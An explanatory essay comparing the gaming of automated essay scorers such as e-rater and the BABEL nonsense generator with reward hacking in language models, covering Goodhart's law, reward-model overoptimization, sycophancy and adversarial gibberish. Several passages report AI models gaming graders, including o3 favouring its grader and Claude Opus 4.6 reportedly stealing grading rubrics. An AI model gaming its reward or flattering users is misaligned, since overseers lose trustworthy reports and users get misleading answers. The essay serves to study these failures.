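Writers usually use "however" and "therefore" to mark a contrast or an inference, so a scorer that counts these words will often correctly pick the better organized essay. But students can insert them where there is nothing to connect. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch that repeated "however," "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in every paragraph. The readers recognized this at once as the result of coaching. Perelman thinks an essay scorer would have rewarded it. That is plausible given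 what worked for the experts who tried to fool e-rater, but nobody seems to have run the Brooklyn College essays through a scorer.

Students can also memorize longer stretches of text. Testing researchers use the term *shell language* for stock phrases that organize an argument and fit almost any topic, such as an opening sentence about examining the assumptions behind a claim. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a tool to detect shell language and ran it on more than 200,000 GRE essays. They then had a selection of the essays scored again and found no evidence that shell language had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower, so the original scoring had been lenient, but apparently not because of the stock phrases. This is good evidence that shell language was not earning GRE candidates much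 credit, but weaker evidence about e-rater alone, since human raters also score GRE essays.

Memorized text may sometimes raise e-rater scores. According to Perelman, e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that one reason might be coaching schools, which have students memorize large chunks of text. Human raters may mark such text down as somewhat off topic, while e-rater credits its grammar and structure. Perelman suggests another reason, that e-rater misses many errors in the use of "a" and "the," so candidates who often make those errors lose fewer marks than they would with a human rater. Both explanations could be true, and a difference in average scores cannot show how much each contributes.

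Lists, headings and bold type are the closest equivalent in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues include formatting among the features that policies exploit, along with excessive politeness. Someone who has worked out the steps of a procedure can easily number them, and an annotator comparing two answers can find the main points of a formatted one more quickly. Formatting therefore has some real benefit to the reader, unlike a "therefore" with no argument behind it. It becomes gaming when a model earns a higher reward by splitting a single thought into five bullet points or putting a vague claim in bold.

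### Agreement with the question and with the user

In the Powers study, some essays that received a 6 from e-rater and very low marks from human readers used key phrases from the question but merely agreed with it, when the task was to analyze it. Shared vocabulary is a reasonable sign that an essay is on topic, since such essays naturally use words from the question, but it doesn't show whether the student analyzed the question or only repeated it.

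Reward models also give credit for agreement, though in a different way. E-rater did not measure whether an essay agreed with anything, so the repeated phrases probably earned the credit. A reward model is itself a language model, so it can represent the user's opinion and whether an answer shares it. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*, and Wang and colleagues treat it as another feature that policies learn to exaggerate.

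Annotators do not have to enjoy flattery for this to happen. Suppose that they judge perfectly and always choose the true answer, and that users who state an opinion are right 80 percent of the time. When one answer agrees with the user and the other disagrees, the agreeing answer will win 80 percent of the comparisons. If the reward model cannot tell whether the opinion is true, it fits these choices best with the following bonus for agreeing:

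log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 points

When the user is wrong, a false answer still gets the bonus for agreeing. The annotators made no mistakes, so more careful ones would not help. Developers could remove the bonus by collecting equal numbers of comparisons in which the user is right and in which the user is wrong. But if annotators themselves prefer answers that agree with the user, even balanced data will teach the reward model to favor agreement.

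Neural essay scorers also gave higher marks when Parekh and colleagues added false statements to essays, such as that the world is flat.

### The BABEL generator and the reply from ETS

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates combined several of these features in a program that writes nonsense, the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL). Given one to three keywords, it produces an essay of about 500 words with mostly well-formed sentences, many rare words, and no meaning. They based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater V.2. Meeting once a week, they took only four weeks to write a version that got high scores from all four essay scorers they could access.

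Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to an ETS website that sold e-rater practice scores to people preparing for the GRE. None scored below 4 on the six-point scale, and 16 scored 6. One of the top-scoring essays contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

The result shows that e-rater could give its highest score to a meaningless essay, but not how much each feature contributed, because the essays were also very long. Perelman had lengthened some of them by combining the paragraphs of two BABEL essays, and 14 of the 16 essays that scored 6 had between 950 and 999 words. On the real GRE, unlike on the practice site, a human rater reads every essay.

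In a 2018 reply, Cahill and colleagues at ETS called BABEL an extreme form of gaming and wrote that "no student is likely to generate such incoherent text in a testing situation." They trained software to recognize BABEL essays, and it flagged only 76 of 434,656 essays from real tests. Human experts had already judged those 76 unscorable or given them a 1. This supports their view that candidates do not hand in text like BABEL's, but it does not rule out milder gaming, because the software had learned to recognize BABEL's nonsense, not sensible essays with a few memorized words and phrases added.

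Perelman answers that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist. He had written BABEL to expose a weakness, and no student could have used it in an exam. He argues that the weakness remained, because the newer version of e-rater in ETS's study still gave the nonsense moderate to high scores. He reports that BABEL essays got 3s and 4s on the two GRE-style tasks, 5s about three quarters of the time on a test for future teachers, and almost all 5s on one of the two English proficiency tasks.

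The newer e-rater included a measure of coherence, but Cahill and colleagues explain that it relies partly on transition words, and BABEL's essays contain many of them. They also began work on a more general measure of whether the words in an essay are related in meaning. This measure partly separated BABEL essays from real ones, and how well it did so depended on the task.

ETS is right that BABEL is not evidence of what students do, and Perelman is right that flagging BABEL essays does not make e-rater's score a better measure of writing. For a test that relies on the score, the important question is how much an ordinary student could gain by using some of BABEL's methods. The word replacement study comes closest to answering this, but it tested only one of those methods, and only in a small amount.

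### A top-ranked reward model that preferred gibberish

Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests how well reward models tell better answers from worse ones. They used reinforcement learning to search for text that the reward models would score highly. The search produced gibberish that mixed fragments of several languages, pieces of code and repeated strings.

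They compared this text with answers to the same 100 prompts by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. As a control, they also scored sequences of randomly chosen tokens.

| Text scored | Llama-based: average score | Llama-based: beat GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based: average score | Qwen-based: beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | – | +8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
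| Gibberish, setting A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, setting B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

Zhang and colleagues set up the search differently in each setting. The percentages are easier to interpret than the averages, because they compare texts written for the same prompt, and rewards have no fixed zero across prompts. In setting B, the Llama-based reward model scored each of the 800 pieces of gibberish higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

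The reward model does not simply give high scores to anything unfamiliar. It scored random tokens far below GPT-5's answers, and the text in setting B averaged even lower before any training, at −18.15. The high scores therefore belong to particular patterns that the search had to find.

This failure differs from BABEL's. BABEL used rare words, connectives and length because human raters had tended to give higher marks to essays that had them, whereas annotators are unlikely to have preferred answers with strings of code and stray foreign words. In setting A, with the Llama-based reward model, cutting off the last eighth of the text lowered the average score from above +30 to about +7, so the score did not build up gradually from features that people admire. Human preferences apparently leave the reward for such text almost undetermined, since annotators never had to compare anything like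 it.

The gibberish does not show that a deployed language model would write this way, because Zhang and colleagues ran their search without the KL penalty that usually keeps a policy close to its starting model. That penalty could be very large for gibberish. If a policy writes 2,048 tokens of it, each 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model, the KL divergence is about 2,048, since the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 205 points, whereas the gibberish in setting B beat GPT-5's answers by only 26 points. Real gibberish would probably be much less likely under the starting model, which would make the penalty larger.

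If β is very small or zero, the penalty no longer prevents it. A policy that starts from readable answers might still never produce such text, but some unreadable text appears in ordinary training, as in the creative writing experiment by Jia and colleagues.

### What agreement on ordinary text can miss

Before BABEL appeared, developers already had evidence that essay scorers worked. In 2012 Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner compared programs from nine vendors on about 22,000 essays from six states, in the competition that produced the ASAP collection. They concluded that the programs' scores were similar to human raters' scores, and the press reported this as a victory for the programs.

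Perelman disputes the comparison, partly because of how Shermis and Hamner measured agreement. They compared the two human readers with each other but compared each program with the *resolved score*, a single official mark derived from the readers' scores. For four of the eight sets of essays, the resolved score was the higher of the readers' two scores.

Suppose an essay is on the border between 3 and 4, and each of two readers is equally likely to give either mark. The possible pairs of marks are 3-3, 3-4, 4-3 and 4-4, so the readers agree half of the time. The resolved score is the higher mark, which is a 4 in three of the four cases. A program that always gives such essays a 4 will match the resolved score 75 percent of the time, and will appear more reliable than the readers without being any better at judging essays.

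For three other sets, the resolved score combined the two readers' marks. This also favors the programs, because some of the readers' errors cancel out in the combined score. Perelman does not discuss this effect. If two readers' marks correlate at r, the marks of a third reader of the same quality should correlate with the sum of the first two at about r/√((1 + r)/2). The last column of the table gives this figure for the three sets.

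| Essay set | Correlation between the two readers | Median program with the resolved score | Expected for a third reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .73 | .80 | .78 |
| 7 | .72 | .78 | .78 |
| 8 | .61 | .70 | .68 |

On these sets, most of the programs' apparent lead over the readers disappears when the comparison is fair. A typical program did about as well as another human reader would have. The remaining set, number 2, allows a direct comparison because its resolved score was the first reader's mark alone. For ideas, organization and style, the second reader's quadratic weighted kappa was .80, while the programs' ranged from .62 to .74. The evidence therefore supports a more modest claim than the headlines made, though a stronger one than Perelman suggests.

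Perelman also objected to the essays. Graders had marked four of the eight sets for content or reading comprehension instead of writing ability, and responses in five sets averaged between about 100 and 175 words. Shermis and Hamner had also removed the paragraph breaks. But even with longer essays and identical measures for people and programs, the comparison would not have included text written to raise the score.

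Such text has little effect on measured agreement when it is rare. If e-rater had made the largest possible error on each of the 76 essays flagged in ETS's study, giving a 6 where human raters gave a 1, each squared difference would be 25. Averaged over all 434,656 essays, these errors would add only about 0.004 to the mean squared difference between human and machine scores. One-point differences on 40 percent of the other essays would add about 0.4, roughly ninety times as much. The nonsense essays would therefore hardly change quadratic weighted kappa.

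An automated grader can agree well with people while using little of what makes a text meaningful. Parekh and colleagues studied two neural scorers that reached kappas of .76 and .78 on the ASAP essays. On average, one needed about 31 percent of an essay's words to come within a point of the score it gave the whole essay, and the other needed about 51 percent. The order of the important words also had little effect on the scores. A test on ordinary essays cannot reveal this, because those essays already have the important words in a sensible order.

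First place on RewardBench 2 has the same limitation. It is evidence that a reward model is better than its competitors at telling good answers from bad ones when the answers resemble those in the benchmark. The benchmark would reveal the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found only if it included text discovered by searching for that model's errors.

One alternative is to test the tricks directly. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Derrick Higgins and Michael Heilman altered students' short answers to imitate three strategies: writing more, reusing words from the question, and adding general academic vocabulary. They measured how the scores from three open-source programs changed. The effects varied greatly between programs, and Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could predict them from a program's design alone. Such a test covers only the tricks its designers think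 of, and probably nobody would have thought to include the gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers.

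## What happens when a score is optimized

A developer can use a reward model to improve a language model's answers without further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers call this *best-of-n selection*. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as n grows. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer that a very small reward model scored highest, and the score a much larger reward model gave it.

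| Answers to choose from | Answer chosen | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model picked the right answer from a set of ten, but from a set of a hundred it picked a wrong one that described swirling air. A larger set contains more good answers, but also more that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues warn that results for a single question are much less regular than averages over many questions, as the large model's scores in the table suggest.

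### Why rankings get worse near the top

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. The score then has a correlation of .71 with quality, and the better of two random answers gets the higher score 75 percent of the time. This scorer would be more accurate than the reward models that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT or that Jia and colleagues used for creative writing.

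Among answers with the top 1 percent of scores, the correlation between score and quality falls to about .30, and the higher-scoring of two answers is the better one only about 59 percent of the time. The grader has not changed, but the top scores lie close together while the errors in those scores still vary a good deal, so a small difference in score is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

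Selection still helps in this example. If quality has a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 100 answers will score about 3.5 points above average, and half of that lead will be real. Gao and colleagues give the general formula:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. According to the formula, expected quality always rises with the score, but by less than the score does. Ordinary random error can therefore explain why optimization improves answers less than expected, but not why it sometimes makes them worse.

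### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its relation to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It notes that these often occur together.

*Regressional Goodhart* is the effect of random error. Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest players will be good on average, but they will not be the best.

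High essay scores tend to overstate quality even when every student writes in good faith. E-rater's scores have the same spread as a human rater's. If the two correlated at .7, essays that e-rater placed two standard deviations above the mean would average only 1.4 above it according to the human rater. A scholarship committee that chose essays by e-rater score would therefore find the winners weaker than their scores suggested. Likewise, in best-of-n selection among a language model's answers, part of the chosen answer's lead is error.

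*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the scholarship example, the committee could move every score 30 percent of the way toward the average. That would make its expectations accurate, but the ranking and the winners would stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that no inexact measure can avoid the effect.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection leads to unusual cases in which the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The people who built the proxy may have had too little data to learn the true relation, or the relation itself may change beyond some point. Ordinary essays with rare words and well-formed sentences nearly always mean something, so an essay scorer can do well on them without checking for meaning. BABEL's nonsense essays are unusual because they have these features without meaning anything.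 The gibberish that beat GPT-5's answers is an even more extreme case for reward models. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to strong optimization, which leads to text of a kind that the reward model's training data barely covered, so that superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

A proxy can be almost perfect on ordinary answers and still fail in this way. Suppose that quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a reward model scores 999 out of every 1,000 answers exactly right. The remaining answer has a quality of −3, but the reward model gives it a 7. When shown random pairs, this reward model ranks about 99.8 percent of them correctly. Best-of-n selection gives the following results:

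| Answers to choose from | Chance that at least one is badly overrated | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |

With 1,000 answers to choose from, picking the one with the highest score does worse than picking one at random. The average size of the errors therefore matters less than how often very large ones occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, meaning that the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, quality is *negatively* correlated with the score among the top scores.

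*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. People who read widely tend to know more rare words and to write better. A teacher who notices that good essays contain rare words may have students memorize a list of them. The students' vocabulary scores will rise, but they won't learn what wide reading would have taught them. Manheim and Garrabrant give a blunter example, in which a teacher changes the grades.

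*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a similar problem at OpenAI in 2026. The company had built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then began to mention them excessively, partly because OpenAI used some of the resulting answers to train new models. Mentions of goblins had presumably gone along with the playful style that OpenAI wanted, but adding them to an answer does not produce the rest of that style.

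However, acting on a correlated feature is sometimes useful. Singhal and colleagues rewarded a policy only for the length of its answers, and AI judges preferred the resulting answers.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves a second party with goals of its own. The Utah students who copied one paragraph four times wanted a good mark, while the state wanted to know how well they could write. Unlike the teacher with the word list, who wants better writing but misunderstands what produces it, the students may have understood what good writing requires. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story about colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

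Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to show this form, and they warned that their findings might not hold for stronger ones. There is now some evidence of it. Rogero describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, fine-tuned OpenAI's model o3 on assumptions about what its users, its developers and its grader each preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favored the grader's, and did so more as training progressed. Rogero also cites a report by the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the reward in about 80 percent of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric. But he finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often.

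### The experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

To measure these effects, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human judges would be too expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* reward model, and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They optimized a language model against each of these smaller models, the proxies, and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

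The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues used d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. They found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n selection: quality = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas set the starting model's quality to 0. The coefficient α determines how quickly quality rises at first, and β determines how soon it starts to decline. Both coefficients depend on the reward model and the optimization method. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart. The slope of the proxy's score is greater than α, and they interpret the difference as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

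The best-of-n formula was chosen using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve merely fitted to existing data. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be exactly right when d is very small, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence depends only on n:

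KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The next table uses this formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25. These coefficients are illustrative, not measured.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, with about 147 answers to choose from, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β = 4. Ten answers are enough for most of the improvement. The decline is slow, and the last row lies far beyond what Gao and colleagues tested. In their experiments, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If that continued, the proxy's score would be about twice as high at d = 4 as at d = 2. A developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress, even though the answers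 at d = 4 would be no better than the starting model's.

With the same coefficients, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = 20 and returns to zero at d = 55. The same d can mean very different amounts of optimization in the two methods, so these values do not show that reinforcement learning is safer. Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, starting from the policy that the last step produced, so the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In best-of-n selection, it grows only with the logarithm of n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of d, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

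Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined more slowly. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not. The policy with 6 billion parameters started at a higher quality than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so it did not exploit the reward model any sooner. This is weak evidence about policies in general, since Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

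The main weakness of the experiment is the gold reward model, which is not a perfect judge of quality. In the riddle, it gave the pothole a higher score than the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model's preferences. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between those preferences and what people want is another source of overoptimization. They also note that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the proxies may have shared some of the gold model's mistakes. In that case, the experiment would show less harm than human judges would have found.

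### What later work has confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which adjust the policy without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured quality by the share of comparisons that a policy's answers won with GPT-4 as the judge, whereas Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model. The agreement is more impressive because the measures differ, though GPT-4 is still an AI judge. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

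Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy's KL divergence is at most K, they prove that, under their assumptions, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

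where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data enter the formula for a simple reason. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers and reveal nothing about the rest. The policy therefore cannot do better than to choose the best of those 2M answers, and the best of a growing number of normally distributed values improves very slowly.

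If p is 1, the limit set by the data rises from 3.8σ with 600 comparisons to 5.2σ with 300,000, an increase of only 37 percent for 500 times as much data. The safe amount of optimization also grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons would raise K by only about 0.7.

The proof assumes that one answer's quality can't be predicted from another's. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from some answers to others, so the theory needs experimental support. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They found that the highest true quality a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when they added noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's choices. For the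 smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. They did not use human preferences or train a policy. Instead, they simulated training by giving more weight to high-scoring answers from the starting model. This method cannot produce answers that the starting model never wrote.

### Score inflation in schools

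The closest measurements from education compare scores on two tests of the same skills. Only one test has serious consequences for students or teachers, so nobody has much reason to coach students for the other. If scores rise much faster on the test with consequences, researchers call this *score inflation*. The test without consequences serves a similar role to the gold reward model.

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, made this comparison for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Students had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and their scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes pay. The state published the questions every year, and the next year's were very similar in format and content. TAAS scores rose so quickly in the 1990s that people spoke of the "Texas miracle."

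On NAEP, the national test, fourth-graders in Texas improved significantly more in mathematics than fourth-graders nationally, but by less than their TAAS scores suggested. Eighth-graders showed no such advantage. The gap between white students and students of color was shrinking fast on TAAS, but on NAEP it was much larger and growing slightly. Klein and colleagues point out that many schools spent a lot of class time preparing for TAAS, and that schools with many poor and minority students may have spent more than others, which could have made the gap appear to close when it had not.

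Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, found an even sharper contrast in Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose steeply from 1992 to 1994 while the state's NAEP scores fell slightly. He told Education Week (2008) that the state test gains were "bogus."

One objection is that a state test follows the state's own curriculum, so students might have learned material that NAEP does not cover. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, replies that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflation, because any test samples only part of what students should learn, and teachers can concentrate on the parts and formats that keep coming up. Students may also try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. Klein and colleagues answer that this should lower NAEP scores by a similar amount every year and so should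 not affect the trend.

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* contrasts the Texas study with another RAND report that had praised the state's NAEP gains. The two reports conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Texas could have done well on NAEP compared with other states while its TAAS scores still exaggerated the improvement.

Critics also dispute what causes score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that little evidence supports blaming high stakes and coaching, and notes that one of the main studies did not name its school district or tests. It suggests that researchers have been too quick to dismiss cheating by educators. The inflation is better established than its cause. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. Even if teachers altered answers, scores would still have risen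 without a matching gain in learning.

TAAS consisted largely of multiple-choice questions. Its writing test required written answers, but Klein and colleagues compared the results in reading and mathematics. Their study therefore shows what can happen when schools teach to a test, but it isn't direct evidence about essay-scoring software.

It also shows a milder effect than the one Gao and colleagues found. In Texas fourth-grade mathematics, both scores rose, one faster than the other, as happens before the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves. Kentucky's reading scores look more like the part after the peak, but a slight drop over two years could have other causes. If heavy test preparation did make students worse readers, the reason might also be different, because school hours are fixed and practice tests take time away from reading.

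### How much each can search

The effect is larger in the experiments with models, possibly because they involve more search. A student taking an exam hands in one or two essays and later gets a score, usually with little explanation. Practice websites allow more attempts, but someone still has to write each essay. If choosing the best of ten essays worked like best-of-n selection, the student would stay well to the left of the peak in the illustrative example, where higher scores still mean better writing.

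Coaching companies can search for much longer. They see many students' scores over many years, learn which advice seems to work, and pass it on to the next group. The repeated connectives in the Brooklyn College essays and the memorized passages in GRE essays from China both look like products of this process. But a company may wait months to find out whether a new trick has worked, and it cannot easily separate the trick's effect from differences between students.

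A training run gets feedback almost at once. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model for 600 updates. If such a run scores 256 answers at each update, a plausible number, it scores more than 150,000 in total. A student who wrote one essay a day would need about 420 years to get as many scores. Each update also makes high-scoring answers more likely, so later answers build on what has already worked. Best-of-n selection would have to choose from 24 million answers to reach a KL divergence of 16, but reinforcement learning can go well beyond that by accumulating small changes.

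Knowing how a scorer works can make up for some of this difference. ETS's published description of e-rater helped Perelman's students write BABEL quickly, and a student who knows that an essay scorer rewards length can use that without thousands of attempts. But people can deliberately use only the weaknesses they have thought of or heard about, while reinforcement learning can also find patterns that score well for reasons nobody understands, as it did with the gibberish. The history of essay gaming is therefore probably a better guide to padding and stock phrases than to failures like the gibberish.

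A student who has to write each essay can make only a few attempts. But with a language model to write the drafts and an automated grader to score them, the student could try hundreds of versions in an afternoon.

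## Language models writing for AI graders

A language model can write toward a grader's score without any training, by repeatedly revising a text in response to the grader's comments. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tried this with 23 college application essays that students had written by 2019. One copy of a model acted as the judge. Following a rubric, it marked each essay from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, gave an overall mark, and wrote comments. Another copy, acting as the author, then rewrote the essay. They repeated this for five rounds. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date.

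Pan and colleagues also hired 23 human annotators, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, to mark the essays using the same rubric. Three annotators marked each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same run.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar marks. The judge's marks for the edited essays then rose well above the annotators' and stayed high, while the annotators' marks fell in the last round. Conventions was the only part of the rubric where both the judge's and the annotators' marks kept rising. On the rest, the annotators saw no improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse in later rounds. Grammar may be an exception because it is harder to fake than reflection, since a sentence that looks grammatical usually is.

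One sample run shows how this can happen. A student had written about leading a choral speaking team whose members did not come to practice. The judge gave the details a 5 and asked for vivid sensory descriptions. The author mostly reworded the essay, so that muddy water "splashed" onto the student's pants instead of clinging to them, and the judge raised the mark to 8. The judge then suggested exploring how the experience had shaped the student's leadership style. The author added two sentences at the end claiming that it had, without giving an example, and the mark for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, but the judge lowered the mark for details from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in its marks was unrelated to the text.

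The two copies of the model, author and judge, could each see either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange. When both saw the same number, the judge's marks diverged from the annotators', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model given the same text make the same mistakes, so the author drifts toward writing that both overrate.

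Alternatively, a judge that can see its own advice may give marks for following it. That would fit the choral speaking essay, but it doesn't explain why the gap shrank even when the judge saw more of the exchange than the author did. With only 23 essays, a real gap could also have been too small to detect.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave marks close to the annotators'. Sharing the history was therefore probably part of the problem, and a developer can easily avoid sharing it. But the author never revised an essay in response to the fresh copy's comments. If it had, the fresh copy's marks might have risen too.

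### AI essays scored by e-rater

ETS has tested language models that get no feedback from the grader. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models each write 100 essays on each of two GRE questions. E-rater and trained GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6. The human raters did not know that a machine had written them. The table shows the average scores for six of the models.

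| Writer | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama, first version | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models higher average scores than the human raters did, by a mean of 0.8 points, or 0.6 without the first Llama. On students' essays the average difference should be close to zero, because ETS scales e-rater's scores to have the same mean as human scores. Zhong and colleagues did not check this for their two questions, since they compared the models with students on e-rater's individual features but not on scores.

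Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, attributes the result to how ETS developed e-rater. Students who write correct, well-organized prose often reason well too, so e-rater gives correctness and organization a lot of weight. A language model can produce this kind of prose without good reasoning.

The features partly support this explanation. All ten models had lower error rates than the students for mechanics and usage, and GPT-4o's words averaged 5.9 letters against the students' 5.1. But eight of the ten did worse than the students on style, which penalizes repeated words among other things.

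Length does not seem to explain the difference. A typical student essay had about 600 words and a typical GPT-4o essay about 520, as estimated from e-rater's measures of organization and development, which together approximate word count.

The first Llama is the most extreme case. Human raters gave 78 percent of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them a 4 or higher. The human raters scored essays by Vicuna, the same model after further training, 2.06 points higher than Llama's, but e-rater scored them only 0.51 points higher.

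Nobody had trained these models to raise e-rater's scores, so optimization against e-rater did not cause the inflation. The inflation does not require training on human preferences either, since the first Llama had no such training and its scores were the most inflated. E-rater gives credit for clean prose, which models learn to write by training on large amounts of text.

This would also make e-rater a poor reward for training such a model. It gave every GPT-4o essay a 5 or a 6, while human raters gave those scores to only 61 percent. The reward would therefore start out high and offer little guidance on how to improve the argument.

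Hao writes that the findings do not mean e-rater is flawed, because generative AI has changed the assumptions behind it. He expects the problem to arise mainly in unsupervised assignments, since supervised tests can keep AI tools out. This is a reasonable defense of how ETS uses e-rater in exams. But Perelman had already objected that e-rater's features are evidence of good writing only while people produce them in the usual way, and the study supports that objection.

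### Attacks on AI judges

Other researchers have looked for text that raises a score as much as possible. In 2020 Vyas Raina, Mark Gales and Kate Knill published a paper on universal attacks on systems that assess spoken language. An attack is *universal* if the same added words raise the score of almost any response. A candidate could memorize the words in advance, like the shell language in GRE essays, although they need not make sense.

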